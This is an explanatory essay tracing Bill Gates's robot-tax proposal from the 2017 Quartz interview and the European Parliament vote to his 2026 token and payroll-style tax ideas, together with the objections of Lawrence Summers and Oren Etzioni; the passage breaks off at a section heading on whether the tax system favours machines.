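# Bill Gates's robot tax from 2017 to 2026, and the objections of Lawrence Summers and Oren Etzioni

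## Gates's 2017 proposal and what the European Parliament had removed the day before

In February 2017 Bill Gates proposed that when a robot takes over a person's job, governments should tax the robot at about the same level as the person. The money would make up for the lost tax on the person's wages and help pay for work that people still do better than machines, such as looking after the elderly and teaching children.

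It was surprising that Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and then the richest man in the world, called for a tax on robots, and more surprising that he accepted it might slow their adoption. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replied that the tax risked being "protectionism against progress". Fortune (2026) quoted the phrase again when Gates returned to the idea in an August 2026 essay.

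The proposal starts from how governments tax work. A worker pays income tax on a wage, and the worker and employer also share a payroll tax on it that funds social insurance. Americans often call this tax FICA, after the Federal Insurance Contributions Act. In the US each side pays 7.65% of an ordinary wage towards Social Security and Medicare, the health programme for the elderly. On a wage of $50,000, each pays $3,825, for a total of $7,650 before any income tax. If a machine does the work, there is no wage, so nobody owes these taxes.

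A robot tax is a tax on machines that do work people used to do. A government could charge it once, when a firm buys or installs the machine, every year the firm owns it, or according to how much the firm uses it. A robot has no income and the firm would pay the tax, so headlines such as ITPro's *Robot workers should pay their fair share in tax, says Bill Gates* are figurative.

In a hypothetical case, a worker earns $50,000 a year and costs the firm $53,825, including its half of the payroll tax. A robot can do the same work for $52,000 a year, so the firm installs it. A yearly robot tax of $7,650, equal to the full payroll tax on the worker, would raise the robot's cost to $59,650, and the firm would keep the worker. If the robot cost only $20,000 a year before the tax, the firm would install it anyway and pay the tax. Either way, the government collects $7,650, through the payroll tax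 or the robot tax. The robot tax deters firms from installing robots that would save them less than $7,650 a year, and it raises money from robots that would save them more.

### One sentence in a European resolution

The idea of a robot tax was circulating before Gates took it up. In France, Benoît Hamon, who won the Socialist Party's presidential primary in January 2017, campaigned for a tax on robots to help pay for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. In the European Parliament, Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist and former minister of social security, had drafted a report on robots and the law in 2016. Delvaux raised the possibility of making companies report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, for tax and social security purposes. The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee later backed a text that, according to Out-Law's *New rules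 for robots backed by European Parliament committee*, would be broadly similar to the draft.

The committee's text, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), is dated 27 January. It deals mainly with liability, that is, who pays when a self-driving car or a care robot does harm. It mentions a levy on robots in a single sentence, recital K of the preamble. Recitals are lettered clauses beginning with "whereas" in which members of the Parliament give their reasons for a resolution. Their requests are in the numbered paragraphs that follow.

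The committee reasoned that robots and AI might take over a large part of the work people do without creating enough new jobs to make up the loss. This raised concerns about employment and, "if the current basis of taxation is maintained", about welfare systems and pension contributions. It could also concentrate wealth and influence. The committee therefore said that a tax on the work a robot performs, or a fee for using and maintaining one, "should be examined" as a way to fund support and retraining for workers whose jobs had been reduced or eliminated. It set no rate and did not say who should examine the idea.

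In paragraph 44, the committee addressed the same worry by asking the European Commission, the EU's executive, to study how different scenarios for robots and AI would affect the viability of social security. It also called for "an inclusive debate" on new models of employment and on whether Europe's tax and social systems could last, including the possible introduction of a general basic income.

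Members debated the report on 15 February. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, they stressed the need to examine properly how robots affect the labour market, and Delvaux called for a wide debate while insisting that Europe's robotics industry must stay competitive. They voted the next day. The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), omits the draft's recital K on the levy. The former recital L, which warns that robotics may concentrate wealth and influence in the hands of a minority, becomes recital K. Paragraph 44 now ends after the request to study social security.

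The votes on these passages were close. The minutes list how each member voted, and the figures below come from their Polish edition, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017).

| Text put to the vote on 16 February 2017 | For | Against | Abstaining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recital K: examine a robot tax or fee | 288 | 302 | 22 | Rejected |
| Recital L: robotics may concentrate wealth | 309 | 301 | 9 | Kept |
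| Paragraph 44, study of social security | 582 | 34 | 4 | Kept |
| Paragraph 44, debate on tax systems and basic income | 286 | 328 | 8 | Rejected |
| Recital AD: keep the word "strictly" before "liable" | 451 | 138 | 20 | Kept |
| The whole resolution | 396 | 123 | 85 | Adopted |

Parliament rejected recital K by a margin of fourteen votes. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the liberal group, ALDE, had asked for a separate vote on it. Nearly all of the EPP's members voted against it, as did most of the liberals and most of the conservative ECR group. No socialist or Green voted against it. Nineteen of the 22 abstentions came from Europe of Nations and Freedom, the far-right group that included the French National Front. If those nineteen had voted in favour, recital K would have stayed. Eighteen of them voted to keep recital L, so they were not indifferent to the whole subject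 of robots and inequality.

The 302 votes can't be counted as 302 opinions on taxing robots, because members had to accept or reject recital K as a whole. Several other recitals were voted on in parts, so that members could keep one clause and strike out another, but nobody had asked for that with recital K. A member who shared the committee's fears about pensions but disliked the levy could not vote on them separately, nor could one who liked the levy but thought the forecast of lost jobs overblown. The vote on paragraph 44 is easier to interpret because members did divide the text. Almost all wanted a study of what robots might do to social security, but a majority of 42 did not want Parliament to call for a debate about changing the tax system or introducing a basic income.

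The deletions may also have been necessary for any resolution to pass. When the Parliament asks the Commission to propose legislation, it needs a majority of all its members, which at full strength meant 376 of 751. The resolution received twenty votes more than that. Most EPP members, having helped to strike out the two passages, voted for the result, and without them it would have failed. The record doesn't show whether they would have voted for a text that still contained recital K. Most of the liberals voted against the resolution even after the cuts.

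Sources give two different results for the final vote. EU Reporter (2017) reported 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, and the German broadcaster DW also reported 396 to 123. The European Parliament's own online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. The press figure is correct, since the minutes list the 396 members who voted in favour. The summary's figures were probably copied from the wrong line in the table of votes, because they exactly match the vote two lines above the final result, on whether manufacturers and owners could be "strictly" liable for what their robots do.

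A larger error concerns what the Parliament rejected. Quartz, the business news site that interviewed Gates, reported that European lawmakers had considered and rejected a proposal to tax robot owners. Digital Watch's *European Parliament votes against universal basic income to compensate for disruptions* described a rejected proposal to introduce a basic income. Members had in fact removed a suggestion that somebody examine a levy, and a call for a debate in which basic income would have been one item. Both passages were in a non-binding resolution, so keeping recital K would not have raised any firm's taxes. The Commission did not have to follow the Parliament's recommendations, as EU Reporter noted, though it had to give reasons if it refused.

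The resolution no longer asked anyone to consider a robot tax, but it kept a diagnosis close to Gates's own. Members still accepted that low-skilled jobs in labour-intensive sectors were more likely to disappear, and still asked the Commission to track where robots were creating and destroying jobs. They also asked for a common definition of a smart robot and for the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics.

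### What Gates told Quartz

Quartz published its interview with Gates on 17 February, one day after the vote, but nothing indicates that his proposal was a reply to the Parliament. Gates does not mention Europe anywhere in the transcript; the reference to the vote is in Quartz's introduction. The Washington Times (2017) dated his remarks to that Friday, but Quartz referred only to "a recent interview", so he may have made them before the vote.

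The interviewer, not Gates, brought up the tax, describing it as a way to raise money for retraining displaced workers, for example by taxing the installation of a robot in a factory. Gates agreed ("Certainly there will be taxes that relate to automation"), then made a comparison that people have quoted ever since. A person who does $50,000 worth of work in a factory pays income tax and social security tax on that income. If a robot takes over that work, Gates said, one would expect governments to tax the robot "at a similar level".

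A tax on installing a robot does not quite match a worker's taxes, because it is due once, while the worker pays every year for as long as the job lasts. To match those taxes, a government would have to charge for the robot every year or set a single charge large enough to cover its working life, but Gates did not address this.

Gates's first aim was to protect tax revenue. He said automation lets society make all the goods it makes today while freeing people to care for the elderly, teach smaller classes and help children with special needs, all work that has too few people. These jobs require empathy, which he thought machines still lacked. If displaced factory workers have the training and funding to move into them, he argued, society is "net ahead". Because that funding depends on tax revenue, he said "you can't just give up that income tax" on the factory workers' wages.

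A robot tax equal to the worker's tax leaves the government with the same revenue and the same commitments, so it does not pay for an extra teacher. In the example above, the payroll tax came to $7,650, and even with income tax added, the total is far short of a $50,000 salary. To fund new jobs, the government would also have to capture part of what automation adds to the economy. Gates did say that there were many ways to take the extra productivity "and generate more taxes", but he never said how much more, or how many care and teaching jobs he had in mind.

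Gates's second aim was to slow automation enough for governments to study its effects. When the interviewer asked whether such a tax could avoid discouraging innovation, he said that at a time when people think the arrival of the robot is a net loss, "you ought to be willing to raise the tax level" and even slow adoption "somewhat". Governments could use the delay to find out which communities automation hits hardest, which programmes for moving people into new work succeed, and what those programmes cost. He expected machines to become good enough and cheap enough for several kinds of work at about the same time, such as warehouse work, driving and room cleaning, all within twenty years.

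Gates went further than the Parliament's committee on this point. In recital K the committee treated a levy purely as a source of funds, and elsewhere in its report it insisted that rules for robots must not hold back research and innovation. Gates, whom Quartz called a techno-optimist, was willing to accept somewhat slower automation in exchange for a smoother transition. He also thought the slower path might be better for innovation in the long run, because people who fear new technology more than they welcome it will not shape it for the good it can do. He said taxation is "certainly a better way to handle it" than outlawing parts of the technology. Under a tax, unlike a ban, a firm can still use a machine that is worth the extra cost.

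Gates said that business could not manage the change without government. He thought some of the gains would reach people in the ordinary way, because a richer society buys more things. But if the aim is to reduce inequality, much of the freed labour has to serve people on low incomes, who cannot pay for it themselves, and that takes public money for social services and schools. He liked taxation partly because it lets a government raise the money first and argue about how to spend it later.

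Gates was much vaguer about the tax itself. He named no rate and no tax base (what the government would tax). He said some of the money could come from "the profits that are generated by the labor-saving efficiency" and some "directly in some type of robot tax". He did not expect robot makers to be outraged. The passage on profits is easy to miss because the reprint on the World Economic Forum's website, Delaney's *Bill Gates*, leaves it out. But the Washington Times described Gates as an advocate of taxing companies' profits to fund job training.

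A tax on profits and a tax on the robot itself would have different effects. When the robot that costs $20,000 a year replaces a worker who cost $53,825, the firm gains $33,825, and a tax of about 23% on that gain would replace the $7,650 that the government lost in payroll tax. With the $52,000 robot, the firm gains only $1,825, so even a tax that took the whole gain could not replace the lost revenue. A tax on profits also does little to slow adoption, because a firm that keeps part of the saving still benefits from automating. A tax on the robot itself can both raise revenue and slow adoption, but it would also prevent the use of some robots that would have been worth having. Gates wanted the revenue and was willing to accept slower adoption, but he did not specify how much each tax should contribute to either.

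Bruegel's *Taxing robots* (2017), a review of economists' reactions by the Brussels think tank, noted within a month that the form of the tax was "not entirely clear". The only measure Gates gave, "a similar level", can mean the same dollar amount or the same percentage, and a robot has no wage to take a percentage of. He also had trouble deciding which machines should count. He said innovation comes in many forms, and asked of the screens on which restaurant customers place their own orders, "what do you call that?" He gave no answer and went on to discuss a machine in Silicon Valley that makes hamburgers.

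## How Gates's proposal had changed by 2026

After 2017 journalists kept connecting Gates with the robot tax, mostly by going back to the Quartz interview. In February 2023 Fortune (2023) covered a new book in which Senator Bernie Sanders argued that higher taxes on companies that replace workers with robots could reduce the harm from automation. Fortune added that Gates had been making the same argument "for years". In June 2026 the technology site TechRadar used Gates's 2017 line about taxing the robot as its quote of the day (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). When Gates returned to the subject two months later, he too said only that he had proposed the tax "years ago". The coverage between 2017 and 2026 shows little sign that he refined the idea.

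Gates's view of AI changed more visibly. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, a March 2023 essay, he wrote that only two demonstrations of technology in his lifetime had struck him as revolutionary. The first, in 1980, was of the graphical user interface, the system of windows and icons, and the second was of AI. Fortune (2023) reported that in July he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity and thought people were overdramatic about both its benefits and its dangers.

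By January 2026, Gates was more concerned about jobs. In his annual letter, quoted in Pringle (2026), he said AI had begun to affect the job market and would affect it more over the next five years. He wanted people to use 2026 to prepare and to work out which policies would "best help spread the wealth" and deal with the important role of jobs in society. He did not choose a policy in the letter, and he expected political parties to suggest different ones.

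### The essay of August 2026

On 26 August, Gates (2026) argued in *The choices we make about AI now are critical* that the world needed a plan to make sure the good from AI outweighed the bad. According to CTV News, he thought nobody had yet produced a credible one. The essay ran to nearly 6,000 words but dealt with taxation in a single short passage, headed "Rebalance how we tax labor and capital". Going Concern reprinted the passage for accountants in *Bill Gates Proposes a Tokens and Robots Tax*.

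Gates began the passage with his old worry about revenue. He argued that workers whom AI pushes into different jobs will need retraining and other support. But they will work less and pay less income tax, so government revenue will drop just when demand for these services is greatest. To fill the gap, he proposed taxing AI tokens and robots.

He then argued that the tax system already favours machines, a point he had not made to Quartz. An employer owes payroll tax on a worker's earnings, but can usually deduct the whole cost of a robot from taxable profit in the year of purchase instead of spreading the deduction over the robot's life. Gates said the system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", but gave no figure for how large this effect is.

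Gates expected the tax to slow the move away from human labour "a little" and to raise money for retraining and a stronger safety net. That effect is small compared with the turbulence his essay predicts, among the worst in human history, but he called the tax only part of a wise response. He wanted the money to reach workers who lose their jobs to AI and robots, people whose hours or wages fall, and the communities with the heaviest losses. He wrote that governments should start now to build the systems to deliver it, so that they are ready when the need becomes acute.

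The tax on tokens was new. AI language models process requests and generate replies in tokens, small pieces of text that average about three quarters of a word in English. AI companies count tokens to track usage and bill customers, as Good Morning America explained in its report on the essay. If a firm has a model summarise a 3,000-word contract in 300 words, the model processes about 4,000 tokens and generates about 400. A token tax could be a fixed charge on each token or a percentage of the price, and Gates did not choose between them. Earlier that month, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had proposed a bill to create such a tax. TaxProf Blog carried a *New York Times* item linking the two proposals.

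The proposal covers office work because its tax base includes tokens. In 2017, Gates's examples were mostly of physical work. By 2026, he thought AI was already affecting office jobs and that better robots might threaten manual jobs next, according to The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026). Manufacturing Dive reported that he thought this change would differ from the earlier move from farms to offices, which took several generations and created jobs that needed human thinking. AI can already see, listen, speak and reason, and he expected it to do physical work eventually.

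A tax on robots alone would therefore miss the automation that Gates now thought was coming first. A token tax would also miss a lot of automation, because much of it uses no tokens. The restaurant ordering screens that he had trouble classifying in 2017 can run on ordinary software, so neither tax would cover them unless the law counted them as robots.

His argument about the write-off also applies better to robots than to tokens. A firm that pays for AI by the token has no machine to write off, and it deducts the bill as a running cost, much as it deducts wages. His comparison still holds for payroll tax, which the firm owes on a clerk's wage but not on tokens.

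In 2017 Gates said that some of the money could come from the profits of automation. His 2026 tax passage did not mention profits or give a reason for preferring a tax on use, but another part of the essay suggests one. HCAMag's *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work* (2026) quoted him on a "vicious cycle" in which one company adopts robots and AI, uses the savings to cut prices, and puts competitors under immense pressure to follow. Much of the saving would then go to customers instead of becoming profit, so a tax on profits would collect little from automation, while a tax on robots and tokens would still collect money. Gates did not draw this conclusion himself, and he left room for other taxes by writing "However we raise money" when he turned to who should receive it.

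He also said the tax should be "targeted" so that it does not slow purely beneficial uses of AI, such as making medicine and education cheaper, a condition that was not in the 2017 version. He did not explain how to do this. A token that helps a doctor read a patient's notes looks the same on a bill as one that replaces an insurance clerk, so any exemption would have to depend on who the customer is or what the customer does with the model. Even that might not be enough in education, because AI can make schooling cheaper either by helping teachers or by letting schools employ fewer of them. In 2017, Gates had named teaching as work that displaced factory workers could move into.

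The tax was one of three steps that Gates asked governments to take. He also wanted new national and international institutions to manage the transition, and a category of work, called Human Reserved, that would be kept for people even where machines could do it. His examples were childcare and jury service (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens*). He told Axios that some of this protection could be permanent and some temporary, for workers such as older factory staff who can't realistically change careers (*Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, 2026).

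### An old proposal and old objections

Gates presented the tax as a renewal of his earlier proposal. He recalled that most people had found the idea strange when he first proposed it, and wrote "I'm still a big proponent of it". Reporters mostly treated it as a renewal too. Pringle (2026) wrote in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* that Gates had made the same suggestion nearly a decade earlier, though Manufacturing Dive noted that he had widened it to include tokens. Others gave the tax less prominence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) led with the dangers of AI, and Axios led with the jobs that AI would not be allowed to take.

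Several of the objections in this coverage dated from 2017. Pringle quoted Summers's reply and one by Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's business school, who thought a robot tax would be bad policy given the data then available. Going Concern quoted the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, which said Gates wanted to solve "a problem that does not exist" because robots create jobs by raising productivity. These critics thought the idea was harmful or unnecessary, not just strange. They were responding to a tax on robots, so their objections don't address tokens. More recently, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni wrote in GeekWire that he would adopt the robot tax but thought most of Gates's prescription was wrong.

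CTV News expected significant pushback from Silicon Valley and the Trump administration. But by 2026 some others in the industry supported similar ideas. The News International noted that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had argued for stronger tax policies to spread the gains from AI, and that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had proposed taxes connected to automated labour.

### The payroll tax version and the letter to Congress

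Gates described the tax in a third way in an interview with the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein, released on 29 September as The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates's Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026). A government would define a unit of labour and, "independent of whether that's delivered by a human or robot", charge the FICA tax a human worker would pay. He did not want the pace at which firms automate to depend on cost alone, and said that society does not have to use an AI just because it is cheaper.

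This is more definite than "a similar level", his phrase in 2017, because FICA has a published rate. But "the same FICA tax" could mean the worker's half alone or the full amount that worker and employer pay between them. Either way, the charge would replace none of the lost income tax, which was Gates's starting point in both 2017 and August 2026. FICA money also goes to social insurance, so retraining would need either a higher charge or money from elsewhere.

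A tax on units of labour would also respond differently from a token tax when token prices changed. If a firm used AI to answer customers' emails and the price of tokens halved, a token tax set as a percentage of the price would halve too. The labour tax would stay the same, because the AI would still be doing the work of the same number of clerks. Gates did not say how anyone would measure that work, or whether he meant this tax to replace the token tax or be added to it.

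According to TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026), Gates said the money could come from what companies save by not employing people. This is close to his 2017 remark about profits, but a payroll-style tax, unlike a tax on profits, does not depend on how much a company saves.

On 4 December Gates published an open letter to the incoming Congress, with seven steps for its first 100 days. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, wrote that the letter gave more detail than the August essay on what the US government should do. The fourth step is about jobs. Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, summarised it as better tracking of the job market, retraining now, and tax rules that favour employment. Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, reported the tax request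 more cautiously, as something for lawmakers to consider.

None of the three reports mentions a robot tax or a token tax by name. Tax rules that favour employment could include both, but they could equally mean a smaller write-off for machines or a lower payroll tax on workers. Gates also pointed to the scale of the federal government's response to the Great Depression and the COVID pandemic. He has not estimated how much his taxes would raise, so it is impossible to tell how much of a response on that scale they could fund.

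### The two versions compared

| | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Gates would tax | Robots that take over people's jobs, and perhaps the profits from automation | Robots and AI tokens (August); units of labour, whoever or whatever does them (September) |
| Reason given | Governments lose the tax on the worker's wage; slower adoption gives them time to study the effects | Governments lose income tax as demand for support rises; the tax system favours machines; work has a value beyond output |
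| Use of the money | Retraining, and jobs in teaching and care | Retraining and a stronger safety net, aimed at the people and places with the heaviest losses |
| Expected speed of job loss | Large losses within about twenty years | A small effect so far, growing over the next five years, with some jobs gone for good |
| Left unspecified | The rate, which machines count, and whether owners or makers pay | The rate in August, how to charge for tokens, how to spare medicine and education, and how to measure a unit of labour |

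Gates's plan for the tax money changed as his outlook became gloomier. In 2017 he expected displaced workers to move into new jobs. In 2026 he still wanted retraining, but he also expected people to work less, and his passage on the tax proposed funding the safety net instead of new teaching and care jobs.

Gates overstated how much his view on slowing technology had changed. He told Congress, "I have always wanted technological advances to go as fast as possible," and said that AI had made him feel differently. But in 2017 he had told Quartz that society should be willing to slow the adoption of robots somewhat. He was much more worried about AI by 2026, but he had already been willing to use a tax to slow adoption in 2017.

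The argument that the tax system nudges firms towards machines matters more for the design of the tax. In 2017 Gates was asking for a new charge on machines to protect revenue and buy time. If the tax system already favours machines, he can present the same charge as correcting a bias. A government that accepted this reasoning would set the tax just high enough to cancel the machine's advantage, and could get a similar result without a robot tax by changing the write-off or the payroll tax. Firms would still replace people wherever the machine was cheaper before tax. To keep people in those jobs as well, as Gates's remark to Klein about cost seems to imply, the government would have to tax machines more heavily than workers, not just charge both the same FICA tax.

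## What Summers and Etzioni each rejected

Lawrence Summers in 2017 and Oren Etzioni in 2026 both judged that Gates had understood the problem but chosen the wrong remedy. Summers objected to taxing robots, whereas Etzioni supported a robot tax and opposed the newer proposal to tax AI tokens.

### Summers's column of March 2017

Summers, an economist, ran the US Treasury from 1999 to 2001 and was then president of Harvard until 2006, according to The Week's *Summers out at Harvard, OpenAI amid Epstein furor*. His reply to Gates ran in the Washington Post on 5 March 2017, according to Quartz's *Lawrence Summers says Bill Gates’ idea for a robot tax*. Quartz had published its interview with Gates about two weeks earlier.

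Summers (2017), in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*, began by saying that he usually agreed with Gates on public policy. This time he thought Gates was right about "the gravity of the problem" but "profoundly misguided" about the solution. He numbered three objections:

1. Robots are only one of many technologies that save labour, and neither experts nor the tax authority could reliably separate machines that replace workers from machines that help them.
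2. Many innovations make a product better as well as cheaper, and the innovator collects only a small part of the benefit. Governments therefore have as much reason to subsidise such machines as to tax them.
3. A tax high enough to keep robots from being built leaves society with less to share out. It would be better to have the extra output and redistribute it.

Summers called his third objection, the source of his phrase "protectionism against progress", perhaps the most fundamental. Economists often defend free trade by comparing it to a new technology that lets a country turn one good into another. Nobody would call the technology harmful, they argue, so nobody should call trade harmful either. Summers reversed the comparison, arguing that if it is a mistake to keep out cheap imports, it is also a mistake to keep out cheap machines. Later in the column he added a fourth objection, that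 taxes on technology would probably drive production abroad instead of creating jobs at home.

Summers took the loss of jobs seriously. He thought governments would have to take more responsibility for full employment, through measures such as retraining and wage subsidies, and he expected the subject to define much of the politics of industrial countries for a decade. He also found it puzzling that machines seemed to be destroying jobs at an unprecedented rate while productivity was growing extraordinarily slowly. Replacing workers on a large scale should have raised output per worker, and he did not try to explain the discrepancy.

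In his column, Summers described the robot tax as a way to cushion displaced workers and limit inequality. Gates's main argument, as he told Quartz, was that governments could not afford to lose the income tax on those workers' wages, and Summers did not discuss that loss. He wanted "suitable taxes and transfers" to protect displaced workers, but he did not say what the government should tax once wages made up less of the economy.

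### What Summers has said since

Summers returned to the robot tax at least once, six weeks later, in Marketplace's *Former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers says taxing robots makes no sense* (2017). He again asked why anyone would single out robots, this time with dishwashers and electricity among his examples, and again preferred to enlarge the pie before dividing it. Going further than in his column, he said he did not think resisting technology would be viable even if the whole world did it, and thought it "even less viable" for one country facing international competition. An international agreement on robot taxes would therefore have answered his objection that production would move abroad, but it would not have changed his mind.

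In the same interview, Summers attacked Steven Mnuchin, then the Treasury secretary, for saying that job losses from AI were 50 to 100 years away. He called this "extraordinary and clueless". Summers was much closer to Gates than to the Trump administration on the urgency of the problem.

That interview, from 19 April 2017, is his last known statement on taxing robots. His later remarks on AI are more about its economic effects than about how policy should respond. Daniel (2024) reported in *Larry Summers, now an OpenAI board member, thinks AI could replace* that he thought AI could replace "almost all" forms of labour, though he did not expect a productivity miracle soon. By September 2025 he was more hopeful about productivity and less definite about jobs. In Brunnermeier and Summers (2025), a public conversation with the economist Markus Brunnermeier, he expected AI to save labour in some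 sectors and make workers more productive in others, and he distrusted anyone confident about the long-run balance.

Brunnermeier then relayed an audience question about how to share the gains from AI fairly. Summers said that the government would probably have to raise more in taxes, starting with those most able to pay and relying more on very broad taxes, and would have to expand social insurance. He did not mention taxing robots or tokens. His answer fits his 2017 preference for redistributing a larger pie, but he was not rejecting the robot tax again, because nobody had asked him about one. He also could not have been commenting on Gates's token tax, which Gates proposed eleven months later.

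Summers was also on OpenAI's board when he spoke to Brunnermeier, having joined in November 2023 (Fortune 2025). A token tax would have raised the cost of what the company sells. He wrote his 2017 column more than six years before joining the board.

Summers left the board in November 2025, after a congressional committee released his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In February 2026 he announced that he would retire from his Harvard professorship. Bloomberg's *Summers Retreats Further From Harvard After Epstein Emails* (2026) noted that he had stepped back from public commitments. He does not appear to have replied to Gates's August 2026 essay.

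Gates answered his critics in the essay without naming them. In the passage that Going Concern reprinted, he accepted that the tax was not "optimally efficient" but said the critics had overlooked the value of work to individuals and society. He thought faster innovation would make "a little inefficiency" affordable. This responds to Summers's third objection, but it does not help anyone decide which machines to tax or keep production from moving abroad.

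### Etzioni's column and interview of August 2026

Etzioni is a professor of computer science at the University of Washington and was the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was funded by Paul Allen, who founded Microsoft with Gates. *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (Hutchinson, 2026), an ABC News report based on a telephone interview, gives these details. Etzioni's background gives him more authority on how companies run AI models and charge for them than on tax policy.

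He gave the interview on the day Gates published the essay, and responded at greater length in a column for GeekWire, where he wrote that Gates had "the diagnosis right but the prescription mostly wrong". On the telephone, he told ABC News more mildly that the prescription was wrong "at least in some places". The milder version describes the column better, because in it he accepted one of Gates's measures outright and part of another.

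Etzioni agreed with the diagnosis that AI was hurting young workers first and eroding the wages that are taxed to pay for the safety net. He qualified this by citing Stanford researchers, who found young people falling behind in the occupations most exposed to AI but no displacement across the whole economy. He thought the damage was coming from "jobs that never get posted" rather than from layoffs.

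Etzioni wrote that he would "sign the robot tax tomorrow". As his reason, he briefly repeated Gates's point about payroll tax and the write-off. He did not propose a rate or say which machines would count as robots.

He wanted to drop the token tax. He compared it to taxing keystrokes, because the number of tokens a firm uses does not show how many workers it has displaced. He also argued that the tax would fall on uses Gates wanted to protect, such as tutoring. He added that token prices keep falling and that users could avoid the tax by running models on their own devices or switching to foreign ones.

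**New institutions.** Etzioni objected to new institutions mainly because of the time they would take. Gates had written that they would take years to build and that the world must not move slowly. Etzioni agreed with both points, so he wanted to use existing agencies. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration can rule on AI in medical diagnosis, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue fraud committed with AI, and banking regulators can tell banks that a model's output is no excuse for refusing a mortgage. He did not rule out new bodies, but suggested relying on existing regulators while "somebody works on" the missing ones.

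His examples show that existing law can apply to some harmful uses of AI, but none of them concerns job loss, the part of the diagnosis he had just endorsed. They also don't address Gates's reason for wanting new bodies. In *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint of the August text, Gates wrote that no current institution was designed for a technology that spreads so fast and affects so many parts of life. He warned leaders against dividing the problem among "multiple bureaucratic fiefdoms", and a plan that leaves medicine, fraud and mortgages to separate agencies comes close to doing that.

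Under what he calls "Human Reserved", Gates would keep a job for people on either of two grounds. The first is that the work calls for a human being, as when a doctor tells a patient about an incurable disease. The second is that the people who do it could not easily change careers, such as a 55-year-old who has spent a lifetime in construction. Etzioni called it Gates's "best idea but his most privileged one". He accepted the first ground but rejected the second, arguing that protecting such jobs works only for a while and makes the service more expensive.

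The objection that the protection is temporary is weak, because Gates was willing to phase AI into some jobs over years or decades, which could give a 55-year-old time to reach retirement. The higher cost is a stronger objection. Dropping the second ground would also greatly shrink the idea. Gates told GeekWire that he had been exploring ways to raise the share of work reserved for people to 40%, partly through shorter working days and earlier retirement, and deeply personal work alone is unlikely to fill that share.

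Even for deeply personal work, Etzioni doubted that a rule reserving jobs for humans would be enough, because there may be nobody to do them. Home health and personal care aides in the US earn a median of $34,900 a year, he wrote, and official projections show about 765,000 openings a year through 2034. If the law allowed only humans to provide care while aides remained scarce, the families who could pay most would get them. He wanted public money for more aides, and machines to cover the hours when no aide is there.

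Etzioni disclosed an interest in that last suggestion. He sits on the board of the company behind ElliQ, an AI companion for older people who live alone. He said he joined because ElliQ extends what a caregiver can do instead of replacing the caregiver. Whether ElliQ would owe the robot tax he supports would depend on whether the tax authority agreed that it doesn't replace caregivers.

### How the column invites misreading

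Etzioni endorsed the robot tax and rejected the token tax, but his column is easy to misread because it first counts the two taxes as one proposal. He listed three "treatments" in Gates's essay: new institutions, a tax on AI tokens and robots, and Human Reserved. He then endorsed the robot tax and wrote that he would send back "the other two." By that count, the other two are the institutions and Human Reserved, and he seems to accept the token tax, but he rejects it a few paragraphs later. A reader who remembers only "mostly wrong" and the advice to drop the token tax could wrongly conclude that he opposes both taxes.

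Etzioni treated the robot tax and the token tax as one idea, as Gates had when he proposed both in one sentence with a single justification. GeekWire's news report on Gates's essay also listed them as one idea. If the taxes are counted separately, Gates made four proposals. Etzioni accepted the robot tax, rejected the token tax, thought new institutions would come too late to be the main answer, and accepted half of the Human Reserved proposal.

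### Where the two critics overlap

The table lists five arguments from the dispute. Summers's entries all concern a robot tax, while Etzioni's all concern a token tax because he made no argument against taxing robots.

| Argument | Summers against the robot tax | Etzioni, in GeekWire, against the token tax |
|---|---|---|
| It is hard to define what to tax | Yes | No; tokens can be counted, but the count does not measure displacement |
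| It hits useful innovation | Yes | Yes |
| It shrinks total output | Yes | Not in general; he fears the US would slow down while China did not |
| It drives activity abroad | Yes, production | Yes, the use of AI |
| Better instruments exist | Yes | Yes |

The two men share three of the five arguments, one of which may conflict with Etzioni's own position. He told Hutchinson that "you tax what you want less of", and that a country that slows its own AI in a competitive environment risks being overtaken. A robot tax also slows a country's firms in adopting technology that their foreign competitors are adopting. Etzioni did not explain why this risk should rule out one tax and not the other.

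Etzioni did not mention Summers in his column or in his quoted remarks to ABC News, and nothing indicates that he drew on Summers's 2017 column. People often agree that a problem is real but reject the proposed remedy, and the arguments about innovation and foreign competition are standard objections to many taxes.

Etzioni did not answer Summers either. He did not say how the tax authority would recognise a robot, which was Summers's first objection. At the end of his column he asked Congress to "equalize the tax treatment of labor and capital". One way to do that would be to cut back the write-off for all machines. Because this would not single out robots, it would avoid Summers's first objection, but it would not be a robot tax.

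Summers never addressed Etzioni's reason for supporting the tax. In 2017 he did not mention payroll tax or the write-off, and Gates had not yet argued that together they favour machines. Etzioni's case for a robot tax depends on the size of that advantage, but he gave no figure for it.

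## Whether the tax system favours machines over workers

Gates and Etzioni both say that payroll tax and the immediate write-off for equipment tilt the US tax system towards machines. They are right about payroll tax, but the write-off is a weaker argument because employers also deduct wages in full in the year they pay them.

### A worker and a machine at the same yearly cost

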